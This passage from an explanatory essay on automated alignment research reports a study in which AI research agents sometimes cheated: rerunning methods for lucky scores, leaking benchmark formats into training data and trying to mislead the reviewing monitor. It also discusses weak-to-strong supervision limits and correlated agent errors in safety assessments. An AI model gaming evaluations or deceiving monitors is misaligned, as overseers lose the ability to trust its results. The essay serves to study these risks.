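In August 2026, a related team tested a setup that blocks several of these hacks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so it couldn't extract labels by changing one answer at a time, and it never saw the test questions. Another model read the code before each run and rejected methods that broke the rules. A final benchmark was also hidden from the agents.

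The best methods improved behavior on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the cheating monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

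They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison may favor Sonnet 5, because it chose its data by repeatedly testing against the same kind of audit.

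### Where the analogy may fail

These results may be too optimistic because a small model's errors differ from people's. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. They have had much less training in predicting a small model's mistakes. A strong model trained by people might therefore learn what a person would approve as easily as what is true. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest testing it with human supervisors, such as third-grade children who label data for a strong model.

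They also note that their large models had probably seen similar questions, answered at a human level, during pre-training, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. They have one small piece of evidence against this worry. When AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a newer vision model that had learned from unlabeled images, the newer model did much better than AlexNet.

Measuring performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct labels. Researchers need them to train the teacher and the ceiling model and to score the test. These labels don't exist for a task beyond human ability. A designer could choose a method by its PGR on tasks that people can check and then use it on tasks they can't, but couldn't measure whether it still worked. It might not, since the PGR of Anthropic's second-best method fell from 0.75 on mathematics to below 0 on programming.

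*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important research tasks have no such score. One of these tasks is deciding whether a collection of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release. If developers train research agents on human approval of such decisions, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human errors. A person testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals would probably not let the model see a file named "scheming_test.py", but an agent might.

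The agents' errors may also coincide. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Copies of one model share their training, so they are more likely than a group of people to make the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that people in most fields discover mistakes when later work or practical use contradicts them. Developers might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after releasing the model.
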